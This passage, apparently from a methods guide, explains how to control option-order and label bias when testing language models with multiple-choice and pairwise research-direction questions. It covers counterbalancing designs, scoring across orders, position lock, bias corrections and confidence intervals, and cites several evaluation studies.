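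With four options, running an order and its reverse doesn't fully cancel position preference. Ok and colleagues show that each option gets the combined advantage of either the first and last places or the second and third. A preference that declines steadily from first to last therefore cancels out, but a preference for both ends over the middle doesn't. On their four-option tests, the part that remained was on average about half the size of the whole preference.

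Rotation moves every option one place along and the last one to the front, so four prompts put each option in each place once. A model that chooses the same option in all four gives each letter once. If it gives some letters more often than others over the whole test, the difference must come from questions on which it changed its choice.

Moving only the right answer through the positions doesn't balance the positions of the wrong answers. If the right answer is X and the wrong answers, Y and Z, keep their relative order, the three prompts are XYZ, YXZ and YZX. Z never comes first and Y never comes last, so a model biased toward the last position will seem to prefer Z to Y.

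Running all 24 orders reveals more unstable choices than rotation does, because each choice has more chances to change. Across the open models that Ok and colleagues tested this way, choices changed on an average of 37.7% of questions with rotation and 47.2% with all 24 orders. The results ranked almost identically under the two designs, so rotation is good enough for comparing models. It is weaker evidence about single questions, since about one in ten that were stable under rotation changed under another balanced set of four orders. An evaluator could therefore run all 24 orders on a small sample to estimate how many unstable choices rotation misses.

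Running every order soon becomes impractical as lists get longer, since six options have 720 orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran at most 5,000 orders of each survey question, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.

### Neighbors and the Williams design

Rotating the options puts each one in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which option comes before which. In the rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, option B comes directly after A three times and never directly after C or D. If A is a weak proposal, B might look better by contrast in those three prompts.

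The Williams design fixes this with the same number of prompts:

| Order | Which option directly follows which |
|---|---|
| ABDC | B follows A, D follows B, C follows D |
| BCAD | C follows B, A follows C, D follows A |
| CDBA | D follows C, B follows D, A follows B |
| DACB | A follows D, C follows A, B follows C |

With four options, a balanced set of four orders puts each option in each position once and includes each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbors exactly once. Using a rotation plus its four reversed orders requires twice as many orders and balances neighbors less well, because A is never next to C, or B next to D. With three options, no set of three orders balances both positions and neighbors, so the evaluator needs all six.

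There is a little evidence that an option's neighbors affect how often a model picks it. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU and moved the wrong option that was most similar to the right answer. The model picked this option 43.6% of the time when it was next to the right answer and 33.4% when it wasn't, apparently as a share of its wrong answers. Accuracy was 67% in both cases, so neighbors seem to have affected which wrong option the model chose, but not how often it was wrong. This is only one old model on exam questions, but the Williams design needs no more orders than rotation when there are four options, so there is little reason not to use it.

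### Crossing letters with places

The four versions of the biomedical question shown earlier separate the effect of the letter from that of the place, by combining both orders of the options with both orders of the letters. Wei and colleagues used the same four prompts on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. These are the shares of answers that changed:

| Model | Only the letters swapped | Options moved with their letters | Usual swap (options move, letters stay) |
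|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |

The 7B Llama model almost always chose by an option's position and the 13B model by its letter, but the usual swap makes these two biases look identical.

The same prompts can also measure weaker biases. Suppose a model picks the option labeled A 60% of the time when A is listed first and 52% when A is listed second. If the effects of label and position are additive, their sum is 10 percentage points and the label effect minus the position effect is 2. The label A therefore adds 6 points, and being listed first adds 4.

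Crossing doubles the number of prompts, and an evaluator who only needs a fair score can do without it. In the usual swap, each option appears once in first place with the first letter and once in second place with the second letter, so both biases affect the two options equally. Crossing is useful on a sample of questions when the evaluator wants to know whether letter or place causes the bias, for example before deciding whether to change the markers.

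### Other markers and answer formats

If letters cause bias, one remedy is to replace them. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put an identical dash before every option and had the model write out its chosen answer in full. A second program matched this text to the closest option. Across 13 open models, the new format cut the variance in accuracy between placements of the right answer to about a third of its original value, though accuracy fell slightly.

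Dashes may help less in a research probe. Nowak and colleagues gave the models five solved examples before most questions. When they moved the right answer to a certain letter, they moved it in the examples too, so a model could do well by copying that letter. They showed this with 1,000 questions made of random words. Guessing scores 25% on these, but some models typically scored over 95% in the ordinary format. Dashes make this copying harder, but a probe without solved examples doesn't have the problem.

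Options marked with dashes still appear in an order, so the evaluator still has to run several orders. Removing the markers altogether may even strengthen the effect of position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, studied models that write multiple-choice questions. Without letters, nine of ten models put the right answer first more often, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. This result is only a reason for caution, because writing a question is a different task from answering one. But GPT-3.5's accuracy depended much less on the right answer's position after Zheng and colleagues removed the letters.

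Jeong and colleagues also tried removing the letters, again with Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU. This spread the model's picks more evenly across the options and lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, while shuffling the options lowered it by 3 points. When they did both, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about the level of guessing. They infer that the model had relied on shortcuts. Since each change alone had so little effect, the drop seems more likely to come from an error in matching the answers to the shuffled key.

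Unusual labels can introduce their own biases. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, one model strongly preferred certain options when the labels were lowercase letters, and another did when they were Roman numerals.

A reasonable format for a research probe keeps the labels A and B but asks the model to end with both the letter and the text of its chosen option. This exposes slips, though it doesn't remove any bias. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B gave a letter that contradicted its reasoning, then answered correctly when it had to write the option out. If the letter and the text disagree, the evaluator can set the response aside instead of scoring a pick the model may not have meant.

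### Where the right answer stands across questions

An evaluator who runs every question in a balanced set of orders automatically puts the right answer in each position equally often. An evaluator who runs each question in only one order has to plan for this, especially if a model wrote the questions. Tang and colleagues found that Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of them underused D. Asking the models for an even spread helped, particularly with stronger models, but shuffling the options with a program is more reliable.

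Trehan and Chopra's three-option pilot had an uneven answer key. Over the 105 answers from each model, the authors' option was A 57 times, B 30 times and C 18 times. A program that always answered A would have scored 54.3%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5 and better than six of the nine models.

The uneven key also affected the comparison between models. Trehan and Chopra later measured three models with the authors' option in each position, and their results let us estimate each model's score with either key. Qwen3 Max, which favored C, would score about 40% with the uneven key and 49% with an even one. Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little position bias, would score about 65% with both.

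Leaving the order to a coin flip can also produce an uneven answer key. With 80 two-option questions, the right answer could easily come first in anywhere from 31 to 49 of them. It is better to put the right answer first in exactly 40 questions and choose those questions at random, ideally balancing the order within each source paper or type of question. The program should store the random seed, the starting number that reproduces the shuffle. Pan and colleagues generate their first order from a seed.

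### Placing the right answer where the model seldom picks

Jeong and colleagues propose an alternative to counterbalancing. Their method, also called SCOPE, works as follows:

1. Ask the model 1,000 times to choose between meaningless strings of letters, and record how often it picks each place.
2. For each real question, draw a place for the right answer at random, with a probability proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is how often the model picked that place in step 1.
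3. Put the most similar wrong option at a distance from the right answer, as far as chance allows.
4. Replace the letters with identical dashes.

They claim that this equalizes the "lucky rate", the chance that a model picks the right answer through position bias alone. They state as a theorem that the lucky rate is exactly 1/*n* with *n* options, but they prove only that it is at most 1/*n*, and that it equals 1/*n* only for a model without bias.

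The difference is large for a strongly biased model. With two options, if a model picks the first place 90% of the time, SCOPE puts the right answer there in only 10% of the questions. If the model picks without regard to content, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, while an unbiased model doing the same scores 50%. SCOPE therefore penalizes bias instead of canceling it. Putting the right answer in each place equally often does what Jeong and colleagues claim for SCOPE, because the biased model then scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%.

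When Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four-option questions, the lucky rate was 0.4% with SCOPE's placement and 25% without it. The 0.4% rate means the right answer was nearly always in a position that the model had almost never picked in step 1. This kind of placement can lower a score. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when they put right answers only in the positions it chose least. They conclude that the original score was too high, but the second score could just as well be too low.

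The reported improvements are mostly in consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 500 common-sense questions five times each, and the main measure, which rewards giving the right answer all five times, rose from 0.853 to 0.911. But the number of questions it got right in at least three of the five runs fell from 419 to 417, and the number it got wrong every time rose from 34 to 59.

SCOPE is especially unsuited to research probes. As Nowak and colleagues point out, it requires knowing the right answer in advance, so an evaluator who only wants to learn a model's preferences can't use it. It also arranges the questions differently for each model, based on a bias measured with meaningless strings, which may not carry over to research directions.

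### Separate conversations and repeated prompts

Every order needs a new conversation, just as the open-ended proposals did. Otherwise a model may repeat its earlier pick for consistency, which would look like a stable preference, or change it because being asked again suggests the first answer was wrong. Earlier answers can strongly influence later ones. In the random-word questions, some models explicitly referred to the solved examples when choosing a letter, although the questions were meaningless. Different questions should therefore have separate conversations too, with any saved memory turned off.

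The evaluator also needs to repeat some prompts without changing the order, as Ok and colleagues did with their three commercial models, and to compare the same number of answers with and without reordering. When each question was run in four orders, the answer changed at least once on 3.6% of questions for GPT-6.1 Sol, 11.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.2% for GPT-6 Luna. These rates are about double those from running the same prompt twice, mostly because four answers have more chances to differ than two.

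For a two-option probe, a simple solution is to run each order twice. Each question then gives two comparisons between runs of the same order and four between runs of different orders. For Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs, this would take 320 prompts per model instead of 160. It is best to mix the two orders when sending the prompts, so that a change to the model partway through the test doesn't affect one order more than the other.

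### Human participants

Unlike a model in a new conversation, a person who sees the same two research directions again in the opposite order will probably remember the first answer and may repeat it. Trehan and Chopra therefore showed each participant only one order of each pair, chosen at random.

With few participants, choosing the order at random can leave a pair unbalanced. In their pilot, eight of the 23 pairs received exactly four responses. Four people have a one in eight chance of all getting the same order, so we would expect this to happen on about one of those eight pairs. Alternating the order between participants avoids the problem, as long as each person also sees the authors' option first on about half of their questions.

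This design can show whether people as a group favor the first option, but not whether a particular person would have chosen differently in the other order. Unstable choices and both-order accuracy therefore can't be measured for humans, so the evaluator should compare human results with a model's average over the two orders.

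## Scoring answers given in several orders

An evaluator who runs a pair in both orders can use mean accuracy or both-order accuracy, the two scores described earlier. Guessing gives 50% mean accuracy and 25% both-order accuracy. A third method sorts the questions into stable right, stable wrong and unstable, for which a guessing model gets 25%, 25% and 50% respectively. Trehan and Chopra report this split under the names author alignment, stable divergence and unstable choice.

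| Model | Mean accuracy | Stable right | Stable wrong | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Right with probability 0.7 each time | 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trehan and Chopra's pairs | 56.9% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the same pairs | 64.4% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Taste-Bench | 55.7% | 50.6% | 39.2% | 10.2% |
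| GLM-5.2, Taste-Bench | 60.7% | 50.6% | 29.3% | 20.1% |

The other two scores follow from the split. Both-order accuracy is the "stable right" column, and mean accuracy is that column plus half of the "unstable" column, because an unstable choice between two options is right in exactly one of the two orders.

GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same both-order accuracy, but Haiku more often changes its choice when the order changes. GPT-OSS-120B chooses the competing direction in both orders on more than a third of the pairs.

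The choice of score can also change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 each answered 254 of the 502 Taste-Bench questions correctly in both orders. When Pan and colleagues give engineering and research equal weight, Opus 5 leads on both-order accuracy, 55.5% to 53.9%, but GLM-5.2 leads on mean accuracy, 64.0% to 60.3%. If an agent will ask a model once, with the options in random order, mean accuracy is the better estimate of how often the agent will get the right answer. Both-order accuracy better measures how often a model is right in either order.

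A model can get a both-order score near 25% without guessing. On the 69 Taste-Bench questions where justifying the better direction took at least a completed check after the decision point, models averaged 21.0%. They could have been guessing, but a model that chose the wrong direction in both orders on 79% of the questions, and the right one on the rest, would get the same score. The three-way split would distinguish these cases.

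### Noise and position lock

The model in the third row independently gives the right answer with probability 0.7 in each order. Both answers are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The remaining 42% of questions are unstable, although the order has no influence on this model.

A very different model could produce the same row. Suppose it always chooses the right direction on 49% of the questions and the wrong one on 9%. On the other 42% it is position-locked, meaning that it gives the same letter in both orders and so chooses a different direction each time. With one answer per order, an evaluator can't distinguish the two models, but repeating each order reveals the difference:

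| | Noisy model | Partly locked model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changes when the order is swapped | 42% | 42% |
| Choice changes when the same order is repeated | 42% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over five answers in each order | 90% | 70% |

In the last row, a coin flip settles ties. Voting helps the noisy model because its errors are random, but it doesn't help the locked model, whose votes on the locked questions always tie.

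Real models usually combine both problems. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model picks the citation tools in the biomedical question when they come first, and *p*₂ the probability when they come second. If the options are shown in different orders, two answers disagree with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). If the order is the same, they disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) or 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂), depending on the order, and the average of the two is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The different-order probability exceeds this average by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

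The extra disagreement after a swap therefore measures the effect of order, but it grows with the square of that effect, so moderate effects are hard to see. If swapping the order lowers a model's chance of picking an option from 60% to 40%, its answers disagree 52% of the time after a swap and 48% after a plain repeat. A small probe could easily miss that 4-point difference.

Larger order effects are easy to distinguish from the variation between identical requests. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model to compare pairs of statements for replications of political science studies. Resending 493 identical requests changed 1.4% of the winners, while reversing the order of the statements changed 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another.

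Repeating a question is useful only alongside swapping the order of its options, because a model that always answers A would be perfectly consistent across repeats. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how consistently 16 models repeated their verdicts on other models' answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992, but was also among the most position-biased.

The direction of the unstable choices provides another check that needs no repeats. Noise should produce "first both times" about as often as "second both times". In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on pairs of summaries, choosing whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored the second position less strongly, by 68 to 38, but noise would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 200 tries.

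A model can choose the first and second options equally often and still be affected by their order, because it may favor the first option on some questions and the second on others. In the second study in *JEV versus LLMs*, the model had almost no overall preference for either position, but 8.5% of its choices changed when the order did.

### How averaging can hide a position lock

Averaging over orders removes position bias from the score, but it can make a model that always picks the same position look neutral between the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, showed this with 18 value dilemmas that had no right answer, such as fairness against the greatest total benefit, or candor against care. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma with a single letter, 20 times in each order.

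Won and colleagues summarized each model's answers with an index of how consistently the model chose the same side of a dilemma. If *P* is the share of a dilemma's 40 answers that favor one side, the index is the average of 2 × |*P* − 0.5| over the dilemmas. It is 1 for a model that always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 for one that splits its answers evenly on every dilemma.

On the dilemma about fairness, Claude Fable 5 chose one side 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it chose each side exactly half the time and looked perfectly undecided. To detect such cases, Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. The three models with the lowest index also had the most locked dilemmas:

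| Model | Index | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| The other six | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0 to 4 of 18 |

The correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. As Won and colleagues point out, this is mostly arithmetic, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index. The index on the dilemmas where a model wasn't locked is more informative. It was 0.62 for Opus, on seven dilemmas, and 0.87 for Sonnet, on nine. Both had clear preferences on many dilemmas, which the overall average obscured.

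#### The chance floor

Some dilemmas will look locked even if a model is indifferent. In 20 random answers, A and B each have a 41.2% chance of winning the majority, and the rest of the time they tie. The same letter therefore wins in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas.

DeepSeek's 18 is far above this floor. An indifferent model would reach Opus's 11 only about 1.7% of the time but Sonnet's 9 about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues leave Sonnet's result undetermined.

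The majority rule is also crude, because it treats 11 A's out of 20 in each order the same as 20 out of 20. Won and colleagues suggest testing the exact split of letters on each dilemma instead, which would distinguish a strong lock from a majority that arose by chance.

#### Access and reasoning

The lock depended on how the researchers accessed the model. They first used the clients through which people typically reach each model, such as Anthropic's subscription tool for Opus and Sonnet. They then sent the same dilemmas directly to the company's programming interface (API), first without reasoning and then with it enabled. These are the shares of locked dilemmas:

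| Model | Original client | Direct API | Direct API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | No answer without reasoning | 0.22 |

Opus's index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the direct API and was 0.64 with reasoning. DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues treat the higher values as evidence that the low ones didn't measure preferences, but not as the models' true preferences.

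They describe the three conditions as allowing progressively more reasoning, but reasoning explains only part of the change. Opus had reasoning turned off in both of the first two conditions, so the largest improvement came from changing the client. Even in the third, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, and never on nine of the dilemmas. Its final drop from 0.39 to 0.22 is also hard to interpret, because 0.39 is close to the chance floor of 0.34. The evidence that reasoning helped is stronger for DeepSeek, whose original client severely limited its reasoning.

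Won and colleagues also raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 from low to maximum. The share of prompts on which it reasoned rose from 0% to 21.8%, but neither the lock nor the index changed much. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning can remove a lock, because Opus 5 had at most one locked dilemma at any setting.

#### Refusals and the system prompt

Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 74 of 720 answers (10.3%) through the direct API and in none through the subscription client. The reasons it gave were that a single letter would distort its judgment or that the decision wasn't its to make.

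Refusals can also create a false lock. Won and colleagues first read the answers with a program that accepted any A or B in the text. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 answers were refusals or evasions, and the program counted them as choices, which made the dilemma look locked. Accepting only answers that began with A or B removed the problem. But a refusal can also begin with the word "A", so a fixed answer line like the one in Taste-Bench is safer.

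To test whether the client's instructions could cause such differences, Won and colleagues added a typical agent system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Opus's refusals fell from 85 of 720 to none. The share of answers favoring each side moved by an average of 17 percentage points for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. For a model with no preference between the sides, chance alone would move that share by about 9 points, so the prompt probably had an effect.

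The added prompt didn't reproduce the subscription client's results, however. Opus's choices were slightly further from those results with the prompt than without it. The test shows that a system prompt can change a model's choices and make it comply, but it doesn't show what caused the lock in that client.

#### The diagnostic and research choices

Won and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Ask each question in both orders.
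2. Record whether the most common letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked questions beside every index of commitment.
4. Don't interpret a low index until the lock has been ruled out, taking into account the chance floor and the uncertainty in the estimate.
5. If many questions are locked, also report the index for the others.

The fifth step needs care because the remaining questions may be the ones on which the model has the strongest preferences. The index for these questions describes only them and can't replace the overall result.

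If a model picks each of two research directions half the time across both orders, it may find them equally good or may be choosing the same letter regardless of order.

The size of the lock probably doesn't carry over to research probes, which give more context and in many cases let the model reason first. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on every dilemma through its restricted client, but on Taste-Bench, with reasoning at maximum, it was right in only one order on 23% of the questions. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to reasoning alone, but evaluators should at least avoid applying a probe result from one client to an agent that uses another.

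### Flip rate and positional skew

When questions have more than two options, evaluators often check for bias by counting how often a model picks each letter. Ok and colleagues show that the unevenness of these counts equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content when the order changes. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread over the letters.

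The derivation takes three steps. Suppose there are *K* options and the evaluator uses a balanced set of orders, so that a stable question contributes equally to every letter. If *F* is the flip rate and *g* is the share of the flipping questions' answers at a certain letter, the overall share *f* at that letter is

*f* = (1 − *F*)/*K* + *F* × *g*.

Subtracting the even share, 1/*K*, from both sides gives

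*f* − 1/*K* = *F* × (*g* − 1/*K*).

Every letter's departure from an even share is therefore *F* times its departure among the flipping questions. The standard deviation across the letters, a measure of their spread, follows the same rule:

spread of all answers = flip rate × positional skew.

Here are two models with four options per question:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% |
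| Flipping answers at A, B, C, D | 55%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 35%, 21.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% |
| Spread of all answers | 0.035 | 0.035 |

For model X, the flipping answers depart from 25% by 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.10. The average of the squares is 0.03, and its square root is 0.173. Multiplying by 0.20 gives 0.035. X makes a stable choice on 80% of the questions and Y on only 40%, even though the two models look identical by letter counts.

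Similarly, on Ok and colleagues' exam questions, GPT-6 Luna's flip rate was about three times GPT-5.6 Terra's, but the spread of their answers over the letters was nearly the same, at 0.0038 and 0.0030. This is because the answers Luna flipped were more evenly distributed. Part of both flip rates comes from noise, which the formula doesn't separate from order effects.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that the spread of a model's accuracy over the position of the right answer can fall sharply while its flip rate barely changes. When a Llama model reasoned before answering, the spread fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but the flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. An evaluator who looked only at the spread might have concluded that reasoning had nearly eliminated the effect of option order, although more than half of the choices still changed with the order.

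The formula requires balanced orders because otherwise even stable choices can concentrate on certain letters. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders instead, the product typically differed from the actual spread by about a sixth.

### Two ways to correct the answers

If a model's letter probabilities are available, an evaluator can try to remove the bias after the test. One method divides each letter's probability by the letter prior described earlier, which is the model's general tendency to pick that letter. The other multiplies each option's probabilities from an order and its reversal, then chooses the option with the larger product.

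Both methods favor the citation tools in the earlier biomedical example, where the model slightly preferred them but picked A in both orders because of its 60% prior for A. With the citation tools at A, the probabilities were 65% for A and 35% for B. Dividing by the prior gives 0.65/0.60 = 1.08 for the citation tools and 0.35/0.40 = 0.88 for expert oversight. In the other order, the results are 0.45/0.40 = 1.13 for the citation tools and 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 for expert oversight. Multiplying the undivided probabilities across the two orders gives 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.29 for the citation tools and 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.19 for expert oversight.

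Dividing works only if the estimated prior fits the question. If the model's pull toward A on this question were 75%, dividing by a general prior of 60% would leave enough of that pull for A to win in both orders. Multiplying would still cancel the pull if it was equally strong in both orders. This may be one reason dividing leaves so many flips, although Ok and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

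The comparison of methods used open models and questions with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew below are calculated from their average logarithmic changes. The accuracy gap is the difference in score between putting the right answer under the best-scoring letter and putting it under the worst-scoring one.

| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap | Accuracy | Stable wrong |
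|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| Divide by the prior | No change | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combine with the reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Divide, then combine | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Dividing by the prior mainly changes which letters the flipping answers favor, while combining the orders mainly reduces the number of flips. Without correction, which of two models ranked higher depended on the option order in 15.4% of comparisons. Combining reduced this to 10.6%, but dividing didn't change it.

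Combining answers also increased the share of stable wrong answers by more than it increased accuracy. Of the questions whose answers stopped flipping, about 39% ended up with a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option most often across the orders.

For example, suppose that on the biomedical question the model prefers expert oversight to the citation tools by 55% to 45%, and still has a 60% prior for A. It picks A in both orders, so it matches the authors' choice, the citation tools, once. Combining the orders removes the pull toward A, and the model's answer becomes expert oversight, which is wrong under the answer key. Its score on this question falls from half to zero, even though the combined answer represents its preference better.

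Combining the two orders of a pair always leaves a single answer, so the resulting flip rate of zero doesn't show that the model has become more stable. Guessing scores 50% on combined answers, compared with 25% on both-order accuracy. On the Taste-Bench engineering questions, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B scored 30% on both-order accuracy but 53% when Pan and colleagues combined its probabilities from the two orders.

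When useful letter probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can ask the question several times in each order and take a majority vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that repeated trials address random variation and that varying the positions addresses order effects. A vote over equal numbers of answers in each order addresses both, but it measures the model's majority choice over many attempts, which can be much better than its single answers.

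The evaluator can find out which problem the vote has fixed by comparing it with a vote over the same number of answers in one fixed order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) made this comparison for models that pick a score from a list, using ten answers per item. Balancing the orders improved agreement with people only for models with a strong position bias. For other models, repeating a single order worked about as well.

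## How many questions to run and what to report

Claude Opus 4.5 chose the authors' direction in both orders on 44 of Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in the choice of pairs, runs from 44.1% to 65.4%.

A margin of 5 points either side takes far more questions. For a score near 50%, where the margin is widest, the number is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385.

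Halving the margin again would take four times as many.

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The intervals also have zero width when a model gets every question right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which Trehan and Chopra used, or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a line or two of code.

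### Why repeats don't replace questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error. If an evaluator asks *n* questions *K* times each,

variance of the score = (*V*<sub>questions</sub> + *V*<sub>answers</sub> / *K*) / *n*.

*V*<sub>questions</sub> measures how much the model's chance of being right varies between questions, and *V*<sub>answers</sub> measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Asking each question more times reduces only the second term.

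In Miller's example, the chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *V*<sub>questions</sub> is 1/12 and *V*<sub>answers</sub> is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For 80 questions, the margin would fall from 11 points to 6.3 at best, the same as asking 240 questions once each.

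Extra option orders have the same limit, because they add no new research situations. If Trehan and Chopra had treated their 160 answers as 160 questions, their intervals would have been about 30% too narrow. The evaluator should first combine all the answers to a question into one score, then calculate the interval over questions.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a version of his example with true-or-false questions, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly will always get it right at temperature 0, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. *V*<sub>answers</sub> falls to zero, but *V*<sub>questions</sub> triples to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer per question at the normal temperature, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

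### Questions that share a source

Because Trehan and Chopra drew their 80 pairs from 19 papers, a model that misunderstands one paper may get several pairs wrong. The pairs therefore carry less information than 80 unrelated ones. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent questions:

*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

Here *m* is the average number of questions per source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With 80/19 = 4.2 pairs per paper and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 80 / (1 + 3.2 × 0.2), or about 49. The interval around 55% widens to about 41–68%. The 0.2 is an assumption, but anyone could estimate the real correlation from the released answers.

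The effect on the standard error varies a lot between tests. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Taste-Bench has the same problem. Its 48 parallel research questions come from 8 tasks, so with a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same task, they are worth 24 independent questions. Pan and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrap, redrawing individual questions at random many times to see how much the score varies. Their intervals are probably too narrow. Redrawing whole tasks would keep related questions together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly redraws each question with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for this kind of clustered analysis.

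With only 8 tasks, no correction is very reliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also too small when there was little data. A Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks did better, but they tested it on data generated from that same model, so it may do less well on real data. Adding more papers or tasks is better than writing more questions about each one.

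TASTE is harder to correct because its pairs overlap. Baig and colleagues built the 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and four of these account for 40 pairs. When they removed those 40 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%, the estimate for human researchers fell from 77% to 70%, and Fable 5 rose from 60% to 62%.

Fable 5's 60% would have an interval of about 50% to 69% even if the 92 pairs were independent. It is also the best of 19 results, and if 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum, which is some evidence of real ability, but all these scores come from the same pairs. A new set of pairs would be a much better test.

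### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Here are invented both-order results for 112 questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 50 | 20 |
| **Model A wrong** | 8 | 34 |

Model A scores 62.5% and model B 51.8%, an estimated gap of 10.7 points, with an interval from about 2 to 20. McNemar's test uses only the 28 questions on which the models had different results, because the other 84 don't help to tell them apart. If the models were equally good, each of the 28 would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 20 to 8 would occur 3.6% of the time. If we instead treated the scores as separate tests, a gap this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

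This test still assumes independent questions. When several questions share a task, the evaluator can swap the two models' results on randomly chosen whole tasks, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

Pan and colleagues' training experiment gives a clear result by this method. The trained Qwen was right on 104 engineering questions that the untrained one got wrong, and wrong on 34 that the untrained one got right. Chance can't plausibly explain that split, even if the information is halved because questions share tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by only 292 questions to 288. If they differed on just 40 questions, the split would be 22 to 18, which is almost no evidence of which model is better.

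The table shows what different sample sizes allow. The last column assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 25% of the questions, as in the invented example.

| Independent questions | Margin for a score near 50% | Gap between two models that a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 18 points |
| 80 | ±11 | 15 |
| 112 | ±9 | 13 |
| 200 | ±7 | 10 |
| 385 | ±5 | 7 |
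| 1,000 | ±3 | 4 |

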